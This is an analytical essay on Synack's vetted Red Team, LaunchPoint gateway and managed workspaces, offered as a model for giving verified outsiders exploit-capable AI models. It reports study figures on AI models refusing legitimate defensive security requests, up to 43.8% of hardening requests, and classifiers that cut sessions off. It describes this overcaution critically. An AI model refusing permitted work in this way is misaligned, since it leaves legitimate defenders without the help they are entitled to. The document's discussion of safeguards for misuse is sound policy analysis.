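# Synack's vetted researchers and monitored gateway as a model for giving outside researchers exploit-capable AI tools

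## Synack, outside security testing and restricted AI models

Synack is an American company that uses freelance researchers to test other organisations' computer systems for security flaws. It admits researchers to its pool, the Synack Red Team, only after checking their skill, identity and background. It routes their attacks on clients' systems through its own infrastructure, where it records the activity. Jay Kaplan and Mark Kuhr, both formerly of the US National Security Agency (NSA), founded the company in 2013.

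AI developers now have a problem much like the one Synack set out to solve. Their best models can find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Security professionals and thieves both want that ability, so OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to loosen the restrictions on their models for users they have verified. It is unclear whether Synack's way of handling human hackers would also suit people who use these AI tools.

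### Flaws, exploits and permission

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security rules. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers weak procedures and internal controls as well as weak software. *Vulnerability*, a definition from CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of flaws, lists software defects, configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in a system's environment as causes. A system can therefore become vulnerable even if its code hasn't changed, which is one reason organisations test repeatedly.

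Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, a page of teaching definitions, calls an exploit a tool that misuses a vulnerability, or weakness, in a system. It may be a program or just a sequence of steps. For example, CVE-2025-55182, numbered in a public catalogue of known flaws, is a flaw in React Server Components, a toolkit for building websites. Anyone who can exploit it can run their own commands on someone else's server. A defender may want a working exploit to prove that a server is exposed or that a repair has closed the hole, but a thief can use the same exploit to attack the server.

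Organisations pay for two main kinds of outside testing. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for each valid flaw they report. Both depend on a scope, meaning the systems the owner has agreed to have tested and the methods testers may use.

A penetration tester and a criminal may send a server exactly the same data, but the tester has the owner's consent. Under the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, liability depends on whether access was authorised. In its answers to prospective researchers, Synack lists that act among the laws that may apply to their work. It promises only that following the law, the company's terms and the rules for each test "will reduce the risk" of a lawsuit. If a client mistakenly lists an internet address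 that belongs to another firm, a researcher who follows the instructions will attack that firm without its permission. Synack has agreed, subject to conditions, to cover researchers against claims that arise from such a mistake.

### A company between client and hacker

According to Synack's *Leadership* page, Kaplan and Kuhr both hacked for the NSA and worked for the Defense Department. Before building the company, they asked potential customers and people at the NSA whether anyone would let a crowd of outsiders hack a business. In a Stanford eCorner talk, *In Hackers We Trust* (2016), Kaplan recalled hearing that the idea seemed feasible but that they had to address several worries first. The main one, he said, was "How the hell do you trust a hacker". Synack responded by vetting hackers before letting them in, with outside firms helping to check identities and backgrounds across some 40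 countries.

Kaplan also worried about how to know what the researchers were doing from day to day, partly for commercial reasons. If a client's systems grow more secure, the researchers find less, and the client may suspect that nobody is working. So from early on, Synack also used monitoring to give paying customers a record of the researchers' work. The existence of monitoring alone is therefore not evidence that it catches misconduct.

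Clients paid Synack a flat subscription whatever the researchers found, according to *For crowdsourced security startup, a carrot and a hack* (Lev-Ram, 2014). Synack pays the researchers as independent contractors, and they earn most by finding flaws. An internal team sets the price of each flaw, so a client can neither haggle nor reward a favourite. The average payment in 2020 was between $600 and $900, with wide variation, and Kaplan mentioned a top payment of $25,000 in the 2016 talk. Researchers can also take steadier, duller tasks at a fixed price, such as checking for default passwords, which pay $25 to $50.

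Information also passes through Synack. The company does not tell a client who a researcher is without the researcher's consent, unless the law requires it or the company is investigating a possible breach of its rules. Researchers may publish a finding only if the client approves. Clients can send questions through the platform, but Synack is the party that knows both who did the testing and what they tested, so clients have to rely on its judgement of the researchers.

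Lev-Ram reported that Synack had about 15 staff and "hundreds" of researchers in 2014. By 2020 investors valued it at close to $500 million, and *Bug bounty startup Synack valued at $500 million* (Hackett, 2020) listed the Department of Defense, the Department of Health and Human Services and the contractor General Dynamics among its clients. Synack now counts more than 1,500 researchers. Hackett's article follows one of them, Wes Wineberg, who left an internal attack team at Microsoft in 2018 and was earning at least as much freelancing full-time. His hours are unusual, as Synack says most members put in a few hours a week, from anywhere in the world. Synack therefore mostly lacks an employer's ordinary means of control, such as a salary, an office and an on-site manager, and has to use others.

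Synack insists that it is "not a bug bounty program", though the headline of Hackett's article calls it one. It pays researchers per flaw, as bounty programs do, but differs in who may take part and how they reach the target. In an open bounty, such as Google's for its own products, independent researchers report flaws and collect payment without first joining a vetted pool. Kaplan argued in 2014 that most companies neither wanted to deal with the world's hackers in public nor knew how.

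Synack also objects to public bounties on principle. It runs public programmes in which anybody can report a flaw to its clients, but these pay nothing, because public bounties might "encourage, or cover for, less than ethical hacking". The point about cover is the stronger one. If a company has invited everyone to attack it, a person caught probing its servers can always claim to be hunting for a bounty. That excuse isn't available when all invited testers must come through one known channel. The argument holds even though Synack has an interest in making it, as a seller of closed testing that competes with the larger crowd at HackerOne.

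### One request, two kinds of people

Security testers have adopted AI quickly. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports a survey by CREST, a body that accredits testing firms. It found that 81% of providers of threat-led penetration tests (tests modelled on the behaviour of real attackers) use AI beyond experimentation, though with limited autonomy. The newest models can do much more than assist. In December 2026, Kovacs (2026) described in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* how OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that Anthropic announced in September that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, among other abuses, and warned that elaborate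 attacks no longer take sophisticated skills.

Honest and dishonest users ask for the same things, so it is difficult to tell them apart by their requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in a repair or a break-in. The wording doesn't prove that the code belongs to the user.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, from May 2026, shows how much a model's response can depend on who is asking. Its example is a request for a working exploit for CVE-2025-55182, the React flaw described above. For an ordinary user, GPT-5.5 declined and offered a version scanner and detection rules. For a verified defender, the same model built a vulnerable demonstration server and an exploit that worked against it. When asked to run the exploit on a live internet address,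 GPT-5.5 declined even for the verified defender, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group, ran it and took over the test machine.

OpenAI chose these examples, so they illustrate what it intended but do not show how often the system makes mistakes. They do separate two easily confused problems. Running an exploit against one's own demonstration server hurts nobody, but running it against a live address is lawful only if the owner has agreed, and a domain name in a prompt is no evidence of that. OpenAI likewise concluded that wider access would need more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

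The blunt alternative is to block everyone. Anthropic's generally available models come close to this, with safeguards that "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). These safeguards also disrupt legitimate users' work. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, a post on a German technology blog, van de Meer (2026) describes how a safety classifier (an automated filter for dangerous requests and outputs) cut off Claude Opus 5.5 mid-session and an older, weaker model took over. The filter checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger it without typing anything suspicious.

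The best numbers on how often models refuse legitimate security requests come from Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, though they cover three models from 2024 and are weak evidence of how often current ones refuse. The study used 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or watered-down answers as refusals. The rates ran from 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models most often refused requests to harden a system against attack, at 43.8%.

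Oddly, the models refused more often when students said they were on the defending team or in a sanctioned competition, at 21.8% against 11.6% without such a statement. Students may have explained themselves more when asking for riskier things, so the researchers removed the statements from refused requests and tried again. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be luck, since a request that has just been refused can only do as well or better on a second attempt. Still, it makes sense that these statements would not reduce refusals and might increase them, because attackers also claim to be authorised and a model that reads only the conversation cannot tell whether the claim is true.

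Better filters would help with part of this. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical substance and disregarding what the user says about their intentions. The criteria include how much a response would contribute to an attack, how much it would benefit defenders and how often legitimate users are likely to need it. A developer who followed this framework could stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound alarming. But a rule based on content gives the same answer to everyone who sends the same request. For the React exploit, it must either refuse the defender or help the thief. Telling them apart requires information from outside the conversation about who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

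Synack has spent more than a decade collecting that sort of information about human hackers. It also takes part in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Synack's promotional article about these access schemes, *Trusted Access, Human Validation, and the Future of AI Pentesting*, says that "who is acting and why" separates defensive research from harm, and asks for verified identity, declared purposes, auditable activity and firm boundaries. These requirements more or less describe Synack's own product, so the article states the hypothesis but isn't evidence for it.

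### Person, path and place

The hypothesis is that admitting researchers selectively and recording their activity is a workable model for giving outsiders AI tools that can find and exploit flaws. To be workable, the model must limit misuse and still let honest researchers get in and do their work, since a scheme could limit misuse by admitting nobody.

Selective admission controls who takes part, based on their identity, skills and known history, and it happens mostly before the work starts. A clean record is some evidence of how a researcher has behaved so far, but much weaker evidence of what they will do next year if they have a valuable exploit and a large debt.

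Recorded activity covers two separate controls, one over the network path and one over the place of work. Synack routes testing traffic through a gateway called LaunchPoint, where it can monitor and record it. The gateway does not capture attacks launched over a different connection. The second control is a managed workspace, a company-owned remote desktop where the researcher's tools and the client's data are supposed to stay.

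If a Synack researcher finds the React flaw on a client's server, control over the person gives the company a verified name, and control over the path gives it a record of the request used to break in, including the time and target. Only control over the place of work can prevent the researcher from keeping the exploit and a copy of the client's files after the job ends.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar safeguards. In *Cyber Verification Program*, its guide for applicants, Anthropic asks those seeking the tier that covers authorised attacks for background checks, outbound network controls and organisation-controlled devices, which correspond to person, path and place. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists identity verification, defined testing scopes and logging among the safeguards that its partner firms may use, "depending on the work". However,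 Synack runs its own gateway and workspaces, while Anthropic asks the applicant organisation to attest that its network restrictions and background checks are in place.

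## How Synack decides whom to admit

Synack has historically accepted fewer than 10% of applicants to its Red Team, according to its *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers*. The document doesn't give the number of applicants or the reasons most were rejected. A low acceptance rate could mean that Synack screened out many untrustworthy people, or only that the technical test is hard.

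Synack lists five steps: a resume review, a technical assessment, background and identity verification, a behavioural interview, and onboarding with training. The company says the process assesses "skill and trustworthiness", which covers four things a check might show about an applicant:

- Identity: the applicant is the person they claim to be.
- Competence: they can find real flaws and report them properly.
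- Absence of a known record: whoever searched the available records found nothing disqualifying.
- Good intent: they mean to stay within the agreed scope and won't steal or sell what they find.

Of everything on this list, Synack's checks provide the least evidence about good intent, which is what a client most wants to know about. A talented thief with a valid passport and no convictions would have everything else on the list.

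### What each step can show

Synack reviews resumes for "industry and high-level eligibility", according to its guide to faster ways of joining. Its general job posting tells applicants to use their legal name, describe their past responsibilities in detail, and cite only certificates, talks and social profiles that are publicly verifiable. A resume is the applicant's own account, so by itself it is weak evidence of competence. The parts that outsiders can confirm are stronger evidence. For instance, a credit in the public catalogue for discovering a flaw is hard to fake.

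The guide also describes a wait-list review, which isn't among the five steps. Synack uses it to keep the pool in proportion to clients' work, favouring the skills and regions it needs. A good applicant may have to wait because Synack already has enough web testers in their region. If the company counts such people among those it didn't accept, its selectivity partly reflects staffing needs.

Kaplan (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Cybersecurity [Entire Talk]*, described a technical assessment made up of a practical exam and a written one. Synack now runs a private capture-the-flag contest on Hack The Box, a training platform. Players break into deliberately vulnerable machines and prove it by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Capturing the flag is strong evidence of competence, provided that the applicant did the work personally. But it is no evidence of intent, because an honest tester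 and a thief would capture the flag in the same way. Synack concedes this in an article on trust, writing that assessing skills "can only determine a person's capability to perform a given task".

Synack verifies both background and identity. The identity check shows that the applicant matched an official document at the time of the check. It is mainly useful afterward, because it ties a legal name to whatever the researcher does on the platform, and people whose names are on file have more to fear from getting caught. It can't show who is using the account six months later, which matters when members work from home.

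The background check relies on existing records. In its privacy notice for job candidates, which also covers contractors, Synack (2025) says that outside providers may check an applicant's right to work and, "to the extent permitted by applicable law", their employment history and criminal record. Synack says it has researchers in more than 80 countries, and these differ in which records a private company can see. Two members may therefore both have a "clear background" after quite different searches. Synack doesn't specify in the notice which searches it runs in each country, how far back they go or which convictions rule a person out.

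Even a thorough background check finds only what is on record. It should catch an applicant with a fraud conviction in the country where Synack looks, but it will miss someone who has broken into systems for years without getting caught, and it may miss a conviction in a country where the applicant used to live. Synack's guide also gives a commercial reason for the check: clients require a clear background before they let anyone work on their systems.

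The interview comes closest to examining intent. According to the guide, it assesses "team fit", takes the applicant through "required declarations" and gives them a chance to ask questions. An interviewer might notice an applicant who boasts about past break-ins or sees no reason to respect a scope. A false declaration would also give Synack a simple reason to expel a member later. But an applicant who plans to steal data has good reason to prepare agreeable answers, and Synack offers no evidence that interview results predict how members behave.

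Onboarding teaches new members the platform, the tools and the rules of engagement. It mostly protects against honest mistakes, such as running a forbidden kind of attack, and makes it harder for members who break the rules to claim they didn't know them.

Clients can check little of this themselves. Synack's *Information Security Addendum*, a standard attachment to its client contracts, commits the company to measures such as locked doors, video surveillance, password rules and yearly audits. It doesn't require Synack to screen researchers, though the main contract might. Synack normally withholds researchers' names, so clients can't run their own background checks.

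### What the founders' patent describes

A patent by Synack's founders, *Computer system for distributed discovery of vulnerabilities in applications* (Kaplan and Kuhr, 2015, filed May 2014), describes admission in more detail than the company's recruitment pages. The patent describes a possible design, and Kaplan and Kuhr qualify nearly every feature with "may" or "in an embodiment". It therefore shows what the founders had considered but cannot confirm what Synack does.

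In the design, the company keeps a networked computer with known flaws, gives applicants its address and perhaps some login details, and asks them to break in. Applicants may also sit a randomised exam in which they classify security problems in websites, mobile apps and infrastructure. Randomising the questions would presumably make it harder for applicants to share answers. Both tests fit the practical and written exams that Kaplan described two years later, so Synack probably built something like them.

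The assessment may also include a live interview, a background check and a search of the applicant's social media and other online activity. The stated purpose of the online search is to determine that the person is a "white hat", or ethical hacker. This is the most direct attempt to judge intent in any of Synack's documents on admission. It could expose an applicant who brags under their own name, but it would do little against one who keeps a respectable public profile and sells stolen data under another handle, particularly if applicants choose which profiles to submit. Synack's five published steps don't mention such a search.

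Kaplan and Kuhr also write that the company could sort researchers into trust categories instead of only accepting or rejecting them. Clients could choose how much trust and verification they wanted, and a researcher's category could affect their pay. Trusted members would then have higher pay to lose, which would give them a reason to behave well whatever their character. The patent doesn't explain how a researcher would earn a higher category, so it is hard to know whether the categories would reflect conduct or only the number of checks a person had passed.

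Finally, the database could tag each researcher by citizenship, residence and permitted level of government access. Synack seems to have done at least part of this. In older answers to clients, it says that in "special circumstances" it can restrict a test to researchers from the US, or from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The patent's broadest legal claim includes monitoring the traffic between researcher and target, but assessment of the researcher's reputation or skill appears only in a narrower claim. Patent lawyers leave out of the broadest claim whatever an invention can do without, to cover as many imitators as possible. The founders evidently thought a rival might build a monitored system without vetting, but the omission doesn't mean they thought vetting unimportant.

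### Countries, clearances and shortcuts

Synack's general posting excludes anyone who lives or is located in a country or region under US sanctions or trade restrictions, and lists Cuba, North Korea, Syria, Iran, Crimea, China and Russia as examples. The list has evidently changed, since Kaplan said in 2016 that Synack was using researchers in Russia.

The wording concerns where people are, so it doesn't by itself exclude a Russian citizen living in Berlin. Synack says it uses candidates' citizenship, nationality and residence to comply with export-control law. Legal compliance is a sufficient reason for the rule, but there is also a security argument, because a hostile government can pressure people within its reach to hand over what they find, however honest they are. An applicant's exposure to that pressure is almost no evidence about their intentions.

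Synack also turns away employees and contractors of other crowdsourced security and bug bounty companies. This rule appears to guard against commercial conflicts of interest and has little to do with whether a researcher would misuse a client's data.

Synack has narrower rules for government work. In a posting for public-sector testers, it accepts only citizens of countries in the Five Eyes alliance and requires applicants to declare any dual citizenship. It gives priority to people from listed military and government roles, such as Air Force cyber operations officers. Applicants with a security clearance may qualify for additional projects. A clearance is better evidence than a commercial records search because a government has already investigated the person. Serving soldiers and officials can also join. Synack recommends that they talk to their superiors about any restrictions, but leaves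 them to manage conflicts of interest themselves for each opportunity.

Other applicants can shorten the process with a certificate or a referral. Synack's guide lists dozens of certificates and what each lets the holder skip. The table shows some of them. In the table, "host" means servers and other machines on a network, as opposed to websites.

| Route | Resume review | Wait list | Technical review |
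| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSEE, an advanced certificate from OffSec | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped for web and host |
| OSCP, a more basic OffSec certificate | Skipped | Priority | Skipped for web and host |
| CREST Registered Penetration Tester | Skipped | Not skipped | Skipped for web only |
| Hack The Box Certified Offensive AI Expert | Not skipped | Not skipped | Skipped for AI only |
| Referral by an "Envoy", one of up to 20 members honoured each year | Skipped | Priority | Depends on resume and experience |
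| Referral by another established member | Priority | Not skipped | Not skipped |

The guide lists no certificate or referral that lets an applicant skip the interview or the background check. The shortcuts therefore replace one test of competence with another, which seems reasonable. Synack chooses its top tier of training providers partly by how well their graduates are represented among its high-performing researchers. This is some evidence that the certificates predict useful work, but Synack has seen only the certificate holders it admitted, and high performance doesn't guarantee good conduct.

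Synack sometimes claims more for certificates than this. Its article on trust says that it uses government clearances to begin "trust conversations", that it created the certificate routes for people who can't or don't want to get a clearance, and that certificates help newcomers establish their "credibility and trustworthiness". But a certificate can't replace a clearance as evidence of trustworthiness, because it requires an exam rather than an investigation of the holder's life. At most, someone who has spent months and a good deal of money on a security career has more to lose by wrecking it.

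A referral can provide evidence of an applicant's character from someone who may have known them for years. Synack still gives an ordinary referral less weight than most certificates, since a referral moves the resume up the queue but doesn't let the applicant skip any steps. I think this caution makes sense, because people vouch for their friends, and a patient thief could befriend someone who can refer them.

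Synack may also invite someone to join after they successfully report a flaw in its own systems, according to its *Platform Security Overview*. Such a report is evidence of both competence and good conduct, because the person found the flaw and disclosed it when they could have kept it secret. It covers only one occasion, and the prospect of an invitation gave them a selfish reason to be honest. Still, it shows how the person behaved after finding a real flaw, which none of the five steps does.

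### How much screening changes the pool

A process can reject nine in ten applicants and barely change the proportion who are dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply and 20 intend harm. A skill test passes 10% of applicants, whatever their intentions. A background check then removes 30% of the remaining harmful applicants and, by mistake or for irrelevant offences, 2% of the others.

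| Stage | Harmless applicants | Harmful applicants | Harmful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application | 980 | 20 | 2.0% |
| After the skill test | 98 | 2 | 2.0% |
| After the background check | about 96 | 1.4 | about 1.4% |

The figures are expected values, so they can be fractions. The number of harmful people falls by 93%, from 20 to 1.4, and the skill test removes 18 of those 18.6. But the test removes harmless people at the same rate, so the harmful share stays at 2% until the background check lowers it, only to about 1.4%. The harmful people who remain are also the more skilled ones, and could do more damage than most of those who failed the test.

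The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem:

odds of harm after a check = odds before × (pass rate of harmful applicants ÷ pass rate of harmless applicants)

For the skill test, the ratio in brackets is 10% ÷ 10%, or 1, so the odds don't change. However strict a check is, it doesn't change the odds if harmful applicants pass at the same rate as everyone else. For the background check, the ratio is 70% ÷ 98%, or about 0.71. To bring the harmful share down to about 0.2%, the background check would have to catch 90% of the harmful applicants who reached it.

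Whether the number of harmful people admitted or their share of the pool matters more depends on whether Synack needs a pool of a certain size. If it simply admits fewer people, fewer harmful people get in. But if it keeps recruiting until the pool is full, the share determines how many get in. At 1.4%, a pool of 1,000 would contain about 14 harmful members. If a client opened a test to 20 researchers drawn at random from that pool, there would be a roughly 25% chance of including at least one of them. Synack also rotates access to targets among its members, so a harmful member could reach many clients over time.

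Two of the assumptions could easily be wrong, with opposite effects on the result. Harmful applicants might be better hackers than average. If 15% of them passed the skill test, the final share of harmful people would be about 2.1%, slightly higher than among the original applicants. But having to give a legal name and undergo a background check might stop some of them from applying. If half of the 20 stayed away, the final share would be about 0.7%. In this example, deterring harmful applicants lowers the share more than catching them does. Synack would have trouble showing that this deterrence happens, because it can't count the people who never applied.

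### Three difficult applicants

Even when they work as intended, Synack's checks would admit a skilled researcher who has never committed a crime but would copy a valuable customer database if the chance arose. This applicant has genuine documents, an excellent technical result and no criminal record. They can answer the interviewer's questions sincerely, since they may not yet know what they would do. The only protection the admission process provides against this person is a verified name, which may deter them and would help investigators afterwards.

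A self-taught researcher without certificates presents the opposite problem, since they may be honest and capable but have little to prove it. The general route doesn't require a certificate, and the capture-the-flag contest suits them because it measures what they can do. But they must pass the resume review first, and may wait longer than a certificate holder. The public-sector posting is harder for them to satisfy because it requires "demonstrable / documented experience" in at least one kind of security testing. Synack may lose good researchers this way, and their rejection shouldn't be counted as harm prevented.

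The last case is a member who was honest when they joined. Two years later they have lost their main job, and somebody offers them money for access to a client's network. The original checks were accurate but are now out of date. The recurring review that Synack describes to applicants is an annual productivity assessment, which members must pass to stay active. It measures output, so a member who has started stealing data could easily pass. A repeated criminal records check would help only if the member had since acquired a criminal record for something else, and would not reveal the job loss or the offer.

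Synack says that its community team monitors members' online behaviour after admission and removes people "immediately when required", but it does not specify what behaviour the team looks for or how often it has removed anyone. Removal stops a member from joining further tests, but it cannot recover files or exploits they have already copied, and it depends on somebody noticing that they did something wrong.

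## How the gateway and workspace record and limit testing

Synack relies on its gateway and managed workspace to see what its researchers do during a test, since background checks can't show this. In their patent, Kaplan and Kuhr describe how an entire test could run, and a Synack data sheet (2023) lists the controls that the company says it has built. The data sheet is sales material, but it includes some specific claims, such as that Synack records all of its researchers' testing traffic.

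### From assignment to payment

A test begins when Synack and the client agree on which computers and applications are in scope. In the patent's design, researchers see these targets in a web portal, sign up for the project and may have to accept a confidentiality agreement written for that client. The rules of engagement may forbid flooding a server with traffic or tricking the client's employees. The portal typically hides the client's name to avoid biasing the researchers, although a researcher testing a shop's website would presumably recognise the shop.

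The researcher then connects to the gateway, which connects to the target. The gateway may be a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that the company starts when the project begins. Kaplan and Kuhr suggest placing it close to the researcher, so someone in Miami testing a network in New York would connect through a data centre in Miami or Atlanta.

According to Kaplan and Kuhr, researchers typically can't reach a target until the gateway grants them access. This is true of a company's internal network, which is already closed to outsiders. But anyone can open a public website, so there the gateway provides an approved route without blocking the others.

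The approved route still helps the client, because attacks that follow it arrive from a predictable range of Synack internet addresses. The client can set its firewall to let them through, and its security staff can tell testers from criminals. A researcher who attacked from a home connection would look like any other intruder. In the Synack article *Securing at the Rate of Innovation*, Desmond also claims that these addresses show researchers what they may test. That seems to be a mistake, since the addresses identify only the source of the traffic and don't limit which systems researchers can attack.

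A researcher who finds a flaw submits a form with the steps to reproduce it, its impact and any code they used. In the patent, the company checks whether someone else has reported the flaw, then repeats the attack. It can follow either the researcher's steps or the operations that the gateway recorded, so the recording may help confirm a flaw even if the researcher described it badly.

The recording could also expose a dishonest researcher. If it contains a successful break-in that nobody reported, the researcher may have kept the flaw to use or sell. Kaplan and Kuhr don't describe looking for such cases. Staff would have to recognise a successful attack without a report to work from, which is much harder than checking one.

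A confirmed flaw earns a fee. The patent bases it on CVSS, a standard severity score that runs from 0 to 10, which the company calculates from the researcher's answers to four questions:

impact = 10.41 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

exploitability = 12.2 × L

score = (0.6 × impact + 0.4 × exploitability − 1.5) × f

C, I and A stand for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no harm, 0.275 if the flaw affects one user and 0.660 if it affects more. L is 0.704 if the attack works without a login and 0.56 if it needs one. The factor f is 1.176 if there is any impact and 0 otherwise.

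Suppose a flaw lets anyone read many users' data without logging in, but not change or block it. The impact is 6.87, the exploitability is 8.59 and the score is 7.1. The patent's example price range for one kind of flaw in how a website handles database queries is $1,500 to $2,000. A score of 7.1 is 71% of the way up that range, so the researcher would receive $1,855.

Prices in this design are the same for every client, so that researchers know what to expect, but they don't rise with the value of the data to a thief. A researcher who could read a million bank records would earn the same as one who could read a small shop's customer list, if the flaws and scores matched. Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, which encourages quick reporting but doesn't stop the researcher from also selling the flaw.

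### What goes into the record

Kaplan and Kuhr list several kinds of data that the company may log while a researcher works:

- web addresses that the researcher sends to the target, and those of pages that the target generates in response
- keystrokes, for other input to the target
- connection records, which identify the two computers, the ports they used and the protocol
- the packets of data themselves, or matched pairs of requests and responses

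A request-response pair contains much more detail than a connection record. If a researcher exploits the React flaw, the connection record shows only that their gateway session reached the client's server. The request-response pair also shows the command they ran and what the server sent back.

Synack says in the data sheet that it keeps a full packet capture of all Red Team testing and scanning, which should include the network data on the patent's list. Keystroke logging appears in the patent but not in the data sheet, so the patent isn't evidence that Synack does it.

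Most web traffic is encrypted, so a full packet capture shows which computers communicated but hides most of what they sent, unless the company can also decrypt it. Synack doesn't specify in the data sheet whether it decrypts traffic, but it does say it can show clients which "API endpoints" researchers have tested, meaning the addresses at which a web service accepts requests from other programs. Identifying an endpoint usually requires the full web address, which encryption hides, so Synack can probably read at least some of this traffic, either at the gateway or on the researcher's desktop.

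Synack turns the captured traffic into coverage reports, which list the domains and internet addresses that researchers have tested, and counts the hours they spend. A sample display in the data sheet shows 63 researchers signed up and 1,431 hours of work, or about 23 hours each. These numbers help a client interpret a test that finds nothing, because a server that withstood weeks of attack is probably more secure than one that nobody tested. They are of little use for detecting misconduct, because hours spent stealing data would also count as testing.

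Time stamps let a client trace an event on its server to a particular researcher. When many researchers share the same source addresses, an address shows that a request came from the test but not who sent it. HackerOne's *Gateway* guide to identifying hackers explains how to find the sender in Gateway, the company's rival to Synack's product. The client takes the source address, target address, request method and time from its own logs, checks that the source belongs to the gateway, and looks for the matching entry in the gateway's log.

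Desmond says that Synack's coverage reports show "what, when and how much" researchers have tested, so the company must also record times. If a client's server crashed at 3:10 p.m., the record could show that a researcher had just sent it an unusual request, or that nobody on the test had contacted it for an hour. The record can therefore clear a researcher as well as implicate one, provided that Synack's clock and the server's agree.

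According to Desmond, clients can also have data "cleanse[d]" on request. She doesn't say whether this covers the packet captures, or how long Synack keeps data if nobody asks. A client has good reason to want the captures deleted, because they may contain whatever researchers pulled from its servers, including passwords and customers' details. But deletion removes only Synack's copies, and it would also destroy the evidence an investigator would need if the client's files turned up for sale a year later.

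### What the managed workspace adds

With the original LaunchPoint, researchers worked on their own computers and connected through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel to Synack's gateway. Suppose an exploit makes a client's server return 10,000 customer records. The gateway can record the transfer, but it also passes the records to the researcher's laptop, where Synack has no control over them.

In 2019 Synack launched LaunchPoint+, which adds a managed workspace. The researcher's computer serves mainly as a screen and keyboard for a remote desktop that Synack owns. The attack tools run on that desktop, and the 10,000 records arrive there. Synack can set rules for the desktop and wipe it afterwards, which would be hard to do with a researcher's own laptop.

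Synack's workspace seems to have gone from an option to a requirement. In its launch announcement, *Crowdsourced Security Testing that Puts Privacy First*, Synack pitched the workspace for tests that need extra care, such as those involving personal data. By 2023 Synack said that researchers do all their testing in these workspaces, and Desmond writes that members must connect to one before they start.

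In *Google Cloud VMware Engine enables Synack's trusted security platform*, Drachnik explains how Synack built the workspace. The article is Google marketing, but it includes useful details from Todd Humes, Synack's director of infrastructure and security operations. The desktops run on VMware software in Google's cloud. Drachnik writes that most rival companies leave researchers on their own machines, typically with a VPN, so the researchers keep control of the data from a test. Humes claims that the workspace "minimizes the risk of data exfiltration" (unauthorised copying of data out of it) and lets Synack enforce its policies consistently.

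How much the workspace reduces that risk depends on its policies for moving data out. Remote desktop software generally lets an administrator switch off file transfers and the shared clipboard. If Synack does this, the workspace is a real barrier. If researchers can freely move files to their own computers, the main benefit is that the company may have a record of the transfer. Humes doesn't specify which policies apply.

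Synack also provides callback servers, which researchers use to test for flaws that produce no visible response. The researcher sends input that should make the target contact the callback server, and a connection there confirms the flaw. That connection may carry the client's data, and it needn't pass through the gateway because it runs from the target to the server. If researchers used their own servers, the data could end up on a private machine, whereas a Synack-owned server keeps it with the company.

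The last addition keeps different clients' networks apart. Synack can link its systems directly to a client's internal network, so that researchers can test computers that aren't on the public internet. But organisations reuse the same private addresses, and 10.0.0.5 may be a printer at one company and a payroll server at another. A routing mistake could therefore send an attack to the wrong client. Humes says Synack used to rearrange many network routes whenever researchers moved between targets. It now gives engagements separate virtual networks, which he calls an important way of guaranteeing that a test for one client never affects another. The separation should prevent many simple errors, but it isn't a guarantee, because somebody still has to configure the networks correctly.

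### Recording, monitoring, prevention and containment

These controls do different jobs, and it is easy to credit one with what another does. Say that a researcher starts copying a customer database at two in the afternoon:

- Recording lets Synack establish next week that it happened.
- Live monitoring alerts somebody while it is happening.
- Prevention stops the copying before it starts.
- Containment limits the damage, for instance by leaving the copy on a desktop that Synack can wipe.

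| Component | What it mainly provides | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full packet capture | Recording | Covers only traffic that passes the gateway |
| Coverage and hours | Live monitoring of progress | Not designed to detect misconduct |
| Access through the gateway | Prevention, if the target accepts no other route | Can't close off a public website |
| Pause control | Containment | Somebody has to notice a problem first |
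| Managed desktop and callback servers | Containment | Depends on the policies Synack sets |
| Separate client networks | Prevention of attacks on the wrong client | Doesn't restrict misuse within the right client's network |

Of the four, recording is the best documented and live monitoring for misconduct is the least. Kaplan and Kuhr write that monitoring may show whether a researcher is trying to reach prohibited systems. Synack doesn't describe an alarm for this, or staff who watch for it, in its data sheet. One person would need about 36 forty-hour weeks to watch the 1,431 hours in the sample display, so Synack would need software to pick out the suspicious parts. The value of its monitoring would depend mostly on how well that software worked.

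Recording may still deter some misuse, as having a legal name on file does, but only if researchers think that somebody will eventually look.

The pause control lets a client stop a single test with one button. Synack says it then shuts down all the infrastructure for that test and notifies the researchers "in seconds". The company presents this mainly as a way to avoid disrupting a live system, and Desmond notes that the same button resumes the test. Pausing could also cut off a researcher who was misbehaving. Because testers' traffic comes from known addresses, the client can also block it at its own firewall, without depending on Synack. Neither step undoes what a researcher has already done, and a program the researcher started on the client's server may keep running.

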